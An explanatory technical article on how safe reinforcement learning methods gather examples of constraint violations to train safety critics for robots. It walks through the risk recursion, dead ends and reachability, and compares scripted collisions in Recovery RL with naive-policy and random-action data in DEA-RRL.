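# Collecting unsafe trajectories to train safety critics: hand-designed data, data from naive RL policies, and the alternatives

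## What a safety critic is and why it needs examples of failure

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how likely an agent is to break a safety constraint soon, given the agent's current state and proposed action. Robotics researchers use safety critics to block or replace risky actions before the agent carries them out. A critic's training data must include recordings of agents breaking the constraint. Getting those recordings usually means letting an agent crash, fall or spill something, which is the kind of harm the critic is meant to prevent.

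Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train an agent to make sequences of decisions. At each time step the agent observes a state (for a mobile robot, perhaps its position and speed), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent visits and actions it takes.

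Standard RL is online, meaning the agent acts, learns from the outcome and acts again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the offline setting, where the training algorithm receives a fixed dataset and collects no more data. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in that dataset, which may be a person, a script or an earlier learned policy.

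Reward alone does not keep an agent safe. If the fastest route to the goal runs along a wall, a policy trained for speed will take that route and sometimes hit the wall. Safe RL therefore adds a constraint. In its simplest form, the constraint assigns each state c = 1 if the state is a violation, such as a collision, and c = 0 otherwise. A naive policy ignores this constraint, either because it learned from reward alone or because it acts at random.

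### The recursion

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, start from the observation that violations are easy to recognise once they happen (the robot has fallen, the object is on the floor), while the conditions that lead to them are hard to write down. A classifier that labels only the present state gives no warning. The critic has to look ahead, and it does so through a recursion:

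Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policy. A violation ends the episode. At that step c is 1 and the second term is 0, so Q is 1. Everywhere else, the current risk is γ times the average risk one step later. Q(s,a) is therefore the sum, over all future steps k, of γᵏ times the probability that the violation happens at step k. If γ were 1, this sum would be the probability of ever violating the constraint.

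Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, set γ to 0.8 in their first navigation task, with a risk threshold of 0.3. Above the threshold a recovery policy, a second policy trained to reduce risk, takes over from the policy that pursues the task. Put those settings in a straight corridor that ends in a wall, with an agent that moves one cell per step and always drives forward:

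| Steps to the wall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | 0.410 | 0.328 | 0.262 |

Six steps before failure, the risk is below 0.3 and the agent keeps driving. The risk is above 0.3 at five steps, which leaves the recovery policy five steps to turn the agent away.

The estimate mixes how soon a violation will come with how likely it is. An agent three steps from the wall with an even chance of turning away for good has a risk of 0.256, almost the same as an agent certain to crash in six steps. The warning distance also depends heavily on γ and the threshold. When a collision is certain, it is the largest number of steps k for which γ^k exceeds the threshold. Thananjeyan and colleagues' settings give three steps of warning in their second navigation task (γ = 0.65, threshold 0.2) and two in their maze (γ = 0.5, threshold 0.15). Raising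 γ to 0.95 with a threshold of 0.3 would give 23. But a longer warning is not always better. In their plots of the critics, a γ that was too large spread high values over so much of the map that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

The critic is trained on single transitions (s, a, s′, c). For each one, the algorithm computes the right-hand side of the recursion from the critic's current estimates and moves Q(s,a) towards it. Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at zero. The first pass through the data raises the estimate at the wall to 1, because c is 1 there. The second pass raises the estimate for the cell before the wall towards 0.8. Each later pass raises the estimate one cell further back, and all of these increases depend on the one labelled collision.

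### The same data without the collision

If that collision is deleted, every remaining c is 0 and the recursion becomes Q(s,a) = γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]. Let M be the largest absolute value of Q. The right-hand side is γ times an average of numbers no larger than M in size, so M can be at most γM. Since γ is below 1, M must be 0, and the only solution is Q = 0 everywhere. This is an instance of a more general result. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) restates that result, which is that recursions of this type have a single fixed point.

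A critic fitted to violation-free data predicts zero cost for every state it has data on, whether or not the policy would stay safe from there. Nothing in the training run would reveal the problem, because the loss falls to zero even though the finished critic assigns no risk to driving at the wall from one step away. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a proof that a state's true cost value is zero if and only if the policy stays safe from there for good, so a prediction of zero amounts to a prediction of permanent safety.

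The algebra applies only to the states and actions in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that Q-learning, the standard algorithm for such recursions, solves the decision problem that the dataset defines, in which any missing state-action pair keeps its initial value. If the data didn't include the last cell before the wall, a table of values would hold an arbitrary number there. A neural network would probably output a value close to zero, because training has pushed all the neighbouring values to zero.

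Training a safety critic is circular because the critic needs examples of the failures it is meant to prevent. If a policy is safe, c = 0 throughout its trajectories, and the recursion can learn only zero from them. Getting the missing labels takes an unsafe policy, which causes the collisions the critic should avert. Once a critic works, it also reduces its own supply of new failure examples, because the violations it prevents never enter the data. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that learning to be safe "requires visiting unsafe states". *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) goes further by listing demonstrations of deliberate constraint violations as part of the data that safe online learning requires.

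*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that discards old entries as new ones arrive. A large penalty for catastrophes kept these agents safe only while the buffer still held some catastrophes. After that, the network forgot them and the policy could drift back toward them. The paper compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that it should not. Its remedy is to train a separate "fear model" to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a fixed number of steps. A permanent buffer of dangerous states supplies half of every batch used to train this model. The agent no longer has to repeat catastrophes to remember them, but it must still experience some first. That was acceptable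 in these experiments, where a typical catastrophe was losing a life in an Atari game.

### Learning from another policy's failures

A critic can learn from the failures of policies other than the one it protects, because the recursion uses single transitions. What happens when a robot in a given spot moves left depends only on the robot and the room, not on who gave the command. The training algorithm uses the protected policy only to find a′, the action that policy would take in s′, and then uses the critic's estimate for that action. Fujimoto and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning in general, whose targets do not depend on how the experience arose. A person, a script or an unsafe older policy can therefore supply the collisions.

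This freedom has limits in practice. When the protected policy picks an out-of-distribution action in s′, meaning one unlike those in the dataset, the right-hand side of the recursion contains an estimate that no data supports. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that this estimate may be arbitrarily bad. The recursion then passes the error back to earlier states, just as it would a correct prediction of failure. An online agent would eventually try the action and correct the estimate, but this can't happen when the dataset is fixed.

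In an experiment on a simulated one-legged robot, two agents learned at the same time, with the same algorithm and from the same stream of data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced the data. The other did markedly worse in every trial. That experiment concerned reward, where the typical error is to overestimate the value of an untried action. The corresponding error for safety is to underestimate the action's risk. A recovery policy that looks for the action with the lowest estimated risk will tend to find the actions whose risk the critic underestimates most. One response is pessimistic training, which deliberately raises the risk estimates for unfamiliar actions.

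Srinivasan and colleagues identify a related problem when a′ comes from the recorded trajectory instead of the protected policy. If a cautious step is followed by reckless driving and a crash, the critic learns that the cautious step was dangerous. Varied data from bad policies therefore make the critic too pessimistic about good ones. To avoid this, the researchers train the critic on trajectories it has already filtered, so that the behaviour after a safe step is also safe. This corrects the pessimism but again leaves fewer violations to learn from.

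The other limit is coverage, meaning how many of the different ways to fail the dataset represents. Levine and colleagues observe that an offline algorithm cannot explore, so it may never discover high-reward regions that are missing from its data. The same applies to unsafe regions. If every recorded collision in the corridor is head-on, the critic learns nothing about the side walls, no matter how many collisions the dataset contains. Thananjeyan and colleagues accordingly recommend a diverse set of trajectories that violate the constraint in different ways.

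### Dead ends and the worst case

A state can break no constraint and still make failure unavoidable. For example, a car travelling fast towards an obstacle passes a point after which braking cannot stop it in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to define a dead end, a state that will lead to failure whatever policy the agent follows from there. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the idea to patients whose condition no remaining treatment can reverse, and emphasises the states next to dead ends, since these may offer the last chance to act.

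The critic's warning distance matters because of dead ends. Suppose the agent in the corridor is a heavy cart that must brake at least seven steps from the wall to avoid hitting it. Every cell six steps or fewer from the wall is then a dead end. With γ at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy takes over five steps from the wall, which is two steps too late. With γ at 0.9, it would take over at eleven steps, early enough to stop the cart. Lipton and colleagues saw this effect in experiments where their fear model covered only the last few steps before a catastrophe. The model signalled danger only where catastrophe was already inevitable, and it seemed not to help.

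Dead ends are also easy to mislabel during data collection. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes operators who stop a robot whenever it comes close to an obstacle. The last recorded state breaks no constraint, so it is labelled c = 0, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle if the operator had not stopped it. A dataset gathered this way can contain many dead ends but no violations, and a critic trained on it will rate those dead ends as safe.

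To find dead ends, a critic has to estimate the lowest risk that any policy could achieve, which may be far below the risk under the present policy. A novice driver is in danger on a narrow road that an expert could drive safely, but in a dead end even the expert would crash. Zhang and colleagues show that this lowest achievable risk separates safe states from dead ends when the environment has no randomness. It is 0 in safe states and at least γ to the power H − 1 in dead ends, where H is the most steps that can pass between entering a dead end and failing. (The exponent is H − 1 because they count the failure on the step that leads into it.) With γ = 0.8 and H = 4, every dead end has a risk of at least 0.512.

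Control theory has an older tool for the same question, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, whose use in RL Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, survey. It begins with a function h(s) that is positive at a violation and only there, and defines the value of a state as

V(s) = min over policies of max over time of h(s_t)

V is the highest value h will reach from a given state under the policy that keeps that peak lowest. Suppose a car needs 6 metres to stop, and h is minus its distance to a wall in metres, so that h becomes positive if the car passes the wall's surface. From 10 metres away, the best driver stops with 4 metres to spare, so V is −4. From 5 metres away, the best driver overshoots by 1 metre, so V is +1, even though h is still −5 at that moment. A state like this, where h is not yet positive but V is, is a dead end, because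 no policy can avoid failure from there. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign of h and uses the control theory term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which some policy can stay safe for ever.

The case for this value over an expected cost is that real safety problems turn on the worst moment and not on the average, as *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts it. It too has a recursion, which Xue and colleagues give as

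Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′,a′)}

Rao and colleagues explain that the update needs the discount factor to be a contraction, the property that makes repeated updates settle on a single answer.

The reachability value also needs examples of failure. If h is never positive in the data, no term on the right-hand side can push Q above zero, so the critic identifies no dead ends. A graded h, such as a distance, would still rank states by their clearance, but Xue and colleagues note that it is often unavailable in practice. With a yes-or-no h, every state in violation-free data receives the same value. Zhang and colleagues point out that, in offline training, searching for the best a′ also makes the critic more sensitive to out-of-distribution actions, because errors accumulate from one step of the recursion to the next.

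### Three questions about any dataset of failures

Methods of collecting unsafe trajectories differ considerably in the data they produce and the resources they require, and three questions cover most of these differences.

The variety of failures in the data matters because a critic can detect only kinds of failure that its data contain or closely resemble. It will miss failures unlike those the behaviour policy produced.

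A simulator can label every collision exactly, with no extra work. On a physical robot, someone has to build a detector or watch the recordings, and the recursion spreads an error in even one label to the critic's estimates for earlier states.

Published counts of safety violations often leave out those incurred while collecting the dataset. Thananjeyan and colleagues count violations during online training. Zhang and colleagues do the same, so they report zero for a purely offline method, which never acts while it learns, even if its data contain failures. Suppose one team stages 500 collisions to collect data for a critic and then has 10 more during online training, while another starts with no data and has 300. The first team has 290 fewer violations during training but 210 more in total. Which count matters more depends on where the 500 staged collisions took place, since a collision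 in a simulator uses computing time, while one on a surgical robot can break the robot's arm.

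## Hand-designed controllers that steer into obstacles: Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues collected unsafe trajectories with short hand-written scripts that drove the agent into obstacles. Six of their seven datasets came from simulations and one from a real surgical robot. Their method, Recovery RL, trains a safety critic and a recovery policy on this data before the agent starts learning its task.

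### How the method works

Recovery RL trains a task policy on reward alone and a separate recovery policy only on estimated risk. Many earlier methods trained one policy on both objectives, which often conflict. In a preprint of the paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a tight passage on the way to the goal, where the reward encourages the policy to enter and the safety objective encourages it to stay out.

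Training starts offline. The algorithm fits the critic to the staged violations in 10,000 training steps and trains the recovery policy on the same data. The task policy usually starts from nothing. Then the agent begins to act, and every time step follows the same sequence:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the risk of taking that action in the current state.
3. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses another action, and the agent carries out that one.
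4. The algorithm records what happened and uses the growing record to keep training the critic and both policies.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL stores two versions of the step. Suppose the agent is in a maze with its goal to the right. The task policy proposes moving right, into a wall, and the recovery policy moves the agent left instead. The critic and the recovery policy have to learn what the executed action does, so the algorithm stores "left" for them. For the task policy, it stores the proposed action, "right", together with the result of moving left. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this relabelling. It teaches the task policy that choosing "right" in this spot takes the agent further from the goal. Without relabelling, the task policy would get no feedback on its proposal and might keep proposing to drive into the wall. When the researchers switched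 relabelling off, the agent rarely completed its task.

On their project page, Thananjeyan and colleagues describe how this works in the maze. Early in training, the task policy has not yet learned about the walls and repeatedly heads straight for the goal. The recovery policy keeps turning the agent back, so it moves back and forth. Later, the agent reaches the goal with occasional help from the recovery policy, and by the end it hardly needs that help.

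The critic's replay buffer starts with the offline dataset and grows as the agent acts. The scripted violations therefore stay available after the recovery policy has made new violations rare. This helps counter the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues observed in agents that had stopped failing.

Recovery RL tests two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a neural network that learns to output the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based kind learns a model of how the agent moves, uses it to simulate sequences of 5 to 15 actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk. Both learn from the staged data first. That data therefore has to include enough information for the critic to learn where failures happen and for the recovery policy to learn how the agent moves near them.

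### Staging the violations

In the navigation tasks, the agent is a point on a flat map and must not touch an obstacle, a wall or the edge of the workspace. The collection script placed the agent at a random position, drove it toward the nearest obstacle, and repeated this until the dataset was full.

In the manipulation tasks, a simulated gripper has to lift a red block out from among other blocks without toppling any of them. A block that tilts by 15 degrees or more counts as a violation. The researchers scripted the gripper's movements with a proportional controller, which moves it towards a target and slows it down as it gets closer. They also used this kind of controller to record successful demonstrations, with the gripper opening and closing at the right moments to lift the block. To produce failures, they added random noise to the commands once the gripper was close to the block.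 A harder version of the task adds a second arm that sweeps back and forth through the workspace, and hitting that arm is also a violation.

The physical task used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with cable-driven arms. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only a small overhead camera image. As in the navigation tasks, the script started the tip at a random position and moved it towards the nearest obstacle. A separate neural network labelled collisions from the robot's sensor readings and joint positions.

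| Task | Transitions | Violating transitions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | 5.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | 9.7% |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 11.6% |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 1.8% |
| Object Extraction with moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 4.5% |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 17.3% |
| Physical surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 10.8% |

The navigation script produced violations much more often than the manipulation script, probably because driving at a wall always ends in a collision, while a noisy approach to a block only sometimes topples it. One in six transitions in the Image Maze dataset is a violation, compared with one in 55 for Object Extraction.

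Other projects have collected far fewer violations. The dataset for *SRL-VIC* (2024), a safe RL method for tasks in which a robot presses against objects, came from random states and actions chosen as likely to cause violations. Only 185 of its 40,018 transitions (0.5%) contain one. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) studies how to allocate human supervisors across a fleet of robots, and some of its algorithms use a safety critic to help decide which robots need attention. Its datasets contain 376 violations in 19,625 transitions for a humanoid, 63 in 19,938 for a four-legged robot and 47 in 19,954 for a robotic hand. To get more violations, the paper mentions adding noise to the policy or asking people to demonstrate them, as Thananjeyan and colleagues had proposed. These tasks differ too much from Recovery RL's for a fair comparison of methods, but the counts show that 20,000 transitions can contain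 very few failures if nobody deliberately collects them.

Thananjeyan and colleagues concede that collecting their data "requires violating constraints in the environment". They accept this because a person can write or supervise the policy that commits the violations, so the robot avoids "too many uncontrolled examples" once it starts learning. In the preprint's example, a person can show the robot what failure looks like by gently tipping over a glass, which is better than having the robot find out by knocking it off the table.

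The staged collisions could cause damage only on the surgical robot. The researchers chose this robot partly because its high cost and delicate arms make safe learning important, yet their script drove it into obstacles often enough to fill a tenth of the dataset. The physical task in the preprint used an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace instead of a solid obstacle, and software checked whether the robot's instrument tip stayed out of it. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that collecting 10,000 transitions for this version took about three hours. Entering the zone damages nothing, so this method can safely record violations on real hardware, but it only works for constraints on where the robot may go.

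### Results and ablations

The simulated experiments compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and five earlier safe RL methods on the six tasks, using ten random seeds (independent repeats of the training run) for each method. The surgical robot experiments used three seeds and compared Recovery RL with only the unconstrained agent and Lagrangian relaxation, which adds the critic's risk estimate to the training objective as a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight automatically.

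The main measure is the number of task successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. In Object Extraction with the moving obstacle, however, another method completed the task more often. The model-free recovery policy also did much worse than the model-based one in both Object Extraction tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

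The ratio changes sharply when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation cuts that to 50.5. The preprint, which used three seeds per simulated task, reported an advantage of 2 to 80 times. It reported 12 times for the robot, but on the task with the invisible zone, so that figure is not comparable with the later figure of 3 times. The tuning may also have helped Recovery RL a little. The researchers chose the discount factor and risk threshold that suited Recovery RL and reused them for the competing methods so that every critic had the same training procedure, though they tuned the competitors' penalty weights separately.

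The ratio also leaves out the staged violations, which makes a large difference on the robot. Suppose two methods each achieve 100 successes during training, one with 10 violations and the other with 30. The safer method's ratio is 2.8 times as high. If both trained their critics on the robot dataset and each of its 649 violating transitions counted as one more violation, the safer method's ratio would be only 1.03 times as high. Some of those transitions may belong to the same collision, so the true total could be lower, but the staged violations would still far outnumber the ones during training.

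The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, all used the Object Extraction task. Performance fell badly when the critic and recovery policy had no pretraining, but much less when they were pretrained and then not updated during online training. So in this task, the critic and recovery policy learned most of what they needed from the scripted data.

Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 offline transitions, down from 20,000 in the main experiment, and performance dropped significantly only below 1,000. At the dataset's average rate, about 18 of those 1,000 transitions would be violations. A team could stage that many failures by hand in an afternoon, even on a physical robot. But Object Extraction is a favourable case, because nearly all its failures happen in the same place and way, when the gripper bumps a block it is trying to reach.

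### Why violations still happened

For each violation during online training, Thananjeyan and colleagues checked whether the recovery policy was already in control. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, but the agent failed anyway. If it was not, the critic had classified the task policy's last action as safe. The table gives the share of violations that happened with the recovery policy in control, for both the published paper and the preprint. It omits the first two navigation tasks, which had very few or no violations.

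| Task | Model-free, published | Model-based, published | Model-free, preprint | Model-based, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Object Extraction with moving obstacle | 55% | 27% | 94% | 83% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% | 19% | 17% |
| Physical surgical robot | 0% | not run | 0% (invisible zone) | not run |

The figures for Image Maze and the moving obstacle changed so much between versions that they support few conclusions. The results for Object Extraction and the surgical robot changed little, and they point to opposite problems.

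On the surgical robot, the critic missed every violation, even though its training data included 649 violating transitions. Its threshold was only 0.05, and its discount factor was 0.55. An action that is certain to cause a collision one step later has a true risk of 0.55, so the critic must have underestimated the risk of such actions by a factor of at least 11.

One possible reason is that the script's collisions did not resemble the task policy's. The script went straight for the nearest obstacle, whereas a policy heading for a target is more likely to clip an obstacle in passing. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same kind of script supplied the data for Maze, where the critic anticipated most violations. Maze gives the agent its exact position, while the robot worked from an image of 48 by 64 pixels. Errors in the collision labels may also have contributed, as may the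 robot's imprecise cables, which make the result of a command harder to predict. A better recovery policy would not have prevented these violations, because it was never activated. The critic needed more varied failures, more reliable labels or clearer images.

In Object Extraction, the critic detected danger before almost every violation, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. The policy probably had too few examples of retreat to learn from. The script moved the gripper towards the block and then shook it, so the recordings contain many approaches but few examples of a gripper backing away from a block that is about to fall.

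The critic's warning may also have come too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that their breakdown attributes failures after a late warning to the recovery policy, even if the agent could no longer have avoided them. With the model-free settings for this task (a discount factor of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25), the critic gives at most four steps' warning of a certain failure. A high share in the table therefore shows that the critic detected the danger at some point, but not necessarily in time. The researchers suggest that such a critic could still be used to call a human supervisor where recovery is too hard to learn.

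Two later methods fill the gap by recording escapes separately. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 trajectories per simulated task in which a script steers the robot out of a near-failure. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) had people steer the robot by remote control from near-failure back to safety. It recorded 150 such trajectories for each simulated task and 200 for a real robot that plugs in a USB connector. These recordings need not contain any violations, so they add useful data without causing more damage.

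### The case for and against scripts

A team that wants failure data usually has to produce it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, finds that most still consist largely of successful expert demonstrations, and that researchers often discard failed attempts or label them only crudely. A script is a quick way to collect the missing failures. Its author decides how many to stage, where they happen and how hard the robot hits, and a person can stand by to stop the robot. The data also need not come from the task the agent will later learn, so one set of staged collisions could serve every task in the same room.

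A person can also steer the robot into failures directly, without a script. Li and colleagues did this with a real robot arm, in tasks such as pushing a fragile object around a wall. An operator remotely guided the arm into failures that it "would likely encounter" when acting on its own. The team also recorded successful attempts and escapes, and each kind of demonstration took 10 to 20 minutes per task. Collecting a modest number of failures this way is hardly more work than writing and tuning a controller.

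Staged failures are plausibly gentler, but the Recovery RL experiments do not test this. The constraint signal c is 1 for any violation, so a glass that tips over and a glass that shatters count the same. Gentleness could even make the data less useful. If every staged collision is slow, a fast approach to the same obstacle is out of distribution, and the critic's estimate for it is unreliable. This hardly mattered in the navigation tasks, where the agent has almost no momentum and the critic sees only its position. It would matter for the heavy cart in the corridor, which at high speed is in a dead end in places where a slow cart could easily stop. Slow collisions may be the easiest to stage, but a critic trained only on them would learn least about the fast collisions that are most important to prevent.

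A more basic objection is that designers can script only the failures they have thought of. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) describes listing every possible failure scenario as "practically infeasible" and proposes detecting failures from successful runs alone. The objection matters little in a room with fixed walls, because random starting points and a rule to drive at the nearest obstacle will cover most of the walls without anyone listing them. It matters more when failures depend on timing or a sequence of events. In Object Extraction with the moving obstacle, the script aimed the gripper at the blocks, so the data included a collision with the sweeping arm only if the arm happened to be in the way.

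Shithil and Liu provide some evidence of how much this matters. They trained several critics on demonstrations of failure, including a conventional one that outputs a single risk estimate, as Recovery RL's does. They scored each critic by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe trajectories it flags and the share of safe ones it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. In a task where the robot removes the middle block from a stack of three, the conventional critic scored 0.85 under familiar conditions and 0.66 after the scene's appearance and layout changed. In a task where the robot carries a nut to a peg, it scored 0.52 even under familiar conditions and flagged only 23% of the unsafe trajectories. Shithil and Liu attribute the difficulty to the variety of failures in this task, since the robot can fail while grasping, carrying or inserting the nut. This fits the view that demonstrated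 failures work well when a task has one main way to go wrong and poorly when it has many.

Their remedy is a critic that also estimates its own uncertainty, or how little evidence it has for a given state and action. The recovery policy takes over when either the risk or the uncertainty is too high, so a failure missing from the demonstrations can still trigger it if the critic is uncertain enough. To check that uncertainty falls as the data covers a region better, they trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories from one region of failure in the USB task. Its uncertainty about that region fell with each increase. On the real robot, the average number of unsafe events per training run fell from 35 with the conventional critic to 15. In the nut task the improvement was proportionally much smaller, from 358 to 310. These counts cover only online training, not the failures in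 the demonstrations.

Designers can also base their list of failures on experience. *SafeFall* (2025) trains humanoid robots to predict a fall and limit the damage. It first identified six causes of failure in hardware experiments, such as sensor drift, control delays and slipping feet. It then reproduced these causes in simulation, combining one to three in each run according to how often they had occurred together on the robot, to produce 81,920 trajectories. This approach depends less on imagination than a script written from scratch, but some real robots have to fail first, and the simulation will lack any cause that did not come up in the hardware experiments.

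Another option is to collect failures by running a policy. In their simulated tasks, Li and colleagues ran the policy they were about to improve, added noise to its actions and kept the trajectories that failed. They wanted the data to match the failures that would occur in later training, without a designer having to predict them. The drawback is a much larger dataset, between 20,000 and 200,000 transitions per task. They also found that good failure data does not make up for a weak critic. Their own critic uses a learned model of the environment to predict several steps ahead. When they replaced it with the kind used in Recovery RL, the number of failed episodes rose in all four tasks, by between 14% and 92%.

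The Recovery RL experiments cannot show whether scripted failures are better than failures from another source. Thananjeyan and colleagues gave every method with a safety critic the same offline dataset, so those comparisons fairly test how each method uses its critic but don't test the choice of data. The two methods without a critic, an unconstrained agent and one that is penalized for each violation, differ from Recovery RL in both algorithm and data. The ablations vary the amount of scripted data but not its source.

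## Data from an unconstrained RL agent and random actions: DEA-RRL

A team can also collect failures by recording agents that have no reason to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues did this for DEA-RRL, a method named for dead-ends avoidance and recovery. Like Recovery RL, it has separate task and recovery policies, but its critic estimates a different risk. It uses two million transitions from naive policies instead of scripted collisions. All the experiments were in simulation.

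### Where the failures came from

Half of the dataset's two million transitions came from the replay buffer of a soft actor-critic (SAC) agent trained on task reward alone. SAC is a widely used RL algorithm that trains a policy to earn reward while keeping its actions varied. The other million transitions came from an agent that acted at random.

Zhang and colleagues added the random half because they found that failures in the SAC buffer "tend to share similar characteristics". They do not describe the similarity, but one possible cause is that an agent trained only to reach a goal learns to head straight for it, so it hits whatever lies on the direct route at much the same speed and angle each time. Such an agent would seldom back into an obstacle or drift into one sideways.

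Random actions produce more unusual failures than the RL agent does, but they explore less of the environment. An agent that steps forwards or backwards at random along a corridor is typically only about ten cells from its starting point after 100 steps. The two halves of the dataset therefore plausibly complement each other. However, the experiments do not show how much the random half contributed, because the ablations compare training methods and thresholds without changing the mix of data.

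*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial check on the similarity. In this study, an RL agent controlled a simulated factory worker and was rewarded for provoking collisions with a transport robot. The better of the agent's two versions caused more collisions than random walking in 24 of 27 test configurations. The researchers also sorted the collisions into up to nine types by features such as direction and speed. The RL agent tended to repeat certain collisions, yet it found about as many types as random walking did (62 against 59, added up over nine set-ups). The result applies only loosely to a SAC agent, which runs into collisions on the way to its goal rather than looking for them. Still, it suggests that a few kinds of failure may dominate RL data without eliminating the others.

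A replay buffer is also more varied than the trained agent's own behaviour, because it holds experience from every policy the agent had during training. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) trained agents to estimate how close a state is to danger, using trajectories from either their current policy or all their past policies. Using all past policies worked better, which the paper attributes partly to broader coverage of the state space. Recordings of a fully trained SAC agent would probably have been less varied than the buffer.

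Random actions alone can also be enough to train a critic. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) used this approach for a navigating robot because a random policy explores widely and takes few resources to run. The critic estimates the risk of continuing to act at random, which is usually higher than the risk under a competent policy. Wang and colleagues saw agents get stuck where the recovery policy takes over, because the task policy moved them towards the goal and the recovery policy moved them back. A critic that overestimates risk would make this more common. To address the problem, they gave the task policy an extra reward for imitating the recovery policy in risky states.

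### Keeping the last 100 steps

Zhang and colleagues kept only the 100 transitions before each violation and discarded the rest as less relevant to safety, an idea they took from research on testing autonomous vehicles. Otherwise, uneventful driving would fill most of the training batches. After this filter, roughly one transition in 100 is a violation, a higher share than in the *SRL-VIC* dataset but lower than in any of Recovery RL's scripted datasets.

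The 100 steps still contain plenty of safe behaviour. Even with γ at 0.95, a crash 100 steps away adds less than 0.01 to the risk, so the critic learns that the early part of each recording is nearly safe. But the filter removes near misses, in which the agent comes close to an obstacle, gets away and doesn't crash soon afterwards. These recordings show most clearly how to escape. It is unclear how strictly the researchers applied the filter, because they describe the pretraining dataset as containing transitions from both safe and unsafe trajectories.

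In *SAC-Loco* (the name is unrelated to soft actor-critic), Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) use a similar window but label the states differently. Their critic protects a four-legged robot from falling when something pushes or pulls it. They ran the robot's walking policy in simulation under random commands and forces, and saved the 150 time steps before each fall. They then restarted the simulator from each saved state, ran the recovery policy, and labelled the state by whether the robot recovered.

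The critic learns these labels directly, so errors can't spread from one state to another through recursion. Under forces of 300 to 600 newtons, the robot withstood 91% of disturbances with the learned critic and 68% with a simple rule that triggered recovery when the body rotated too fast. Training the recovery policy without the saved states lowered the 91% to 85%. But *SAC-Loco* needs a simulator that can restart from any state, whereas DEA-RRL needs only recorded transitions.

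### Rating the recovery policy

Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then following the task policy. During pretraining, the task policy has learned nothing, so the critic rates many safe states as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues point out on a poster that the agent cannot correct this bias without violating safety. The agent would have to visit a state to discover that it is safe, and the recovery policy prevents that.

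DEA-RRL's critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the recovery policy. The task policy can therefore be clumsy, provided the recovery policy can still rescue the agent afterwards. During pretraining, the recovery policy learns to choose actions with lower estimated risk while the critic updates its estimates. If both reach their optimum, the critic outputs the lowest risk that any policy could achieve after that action. This is never higher than the risk under the task policy, so at a given threshold an ideal DEA-RRL critic allows every action that an ideal Recovery RL critic allows, and usually more.

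It also separates safe states from dead ends, a concept that Zhang and colleagues take from *Dead-Ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. By their lemma, the lowest achievable risk in a dead end that lasts at most H steps is at least γ^(H − 1). An action that leads into a dead end has γ times the risk of that dead end, so its risk is at least γ^H. A rule that allows only actions with a risk below γ^H therefore keeps the agent out of every dead end.

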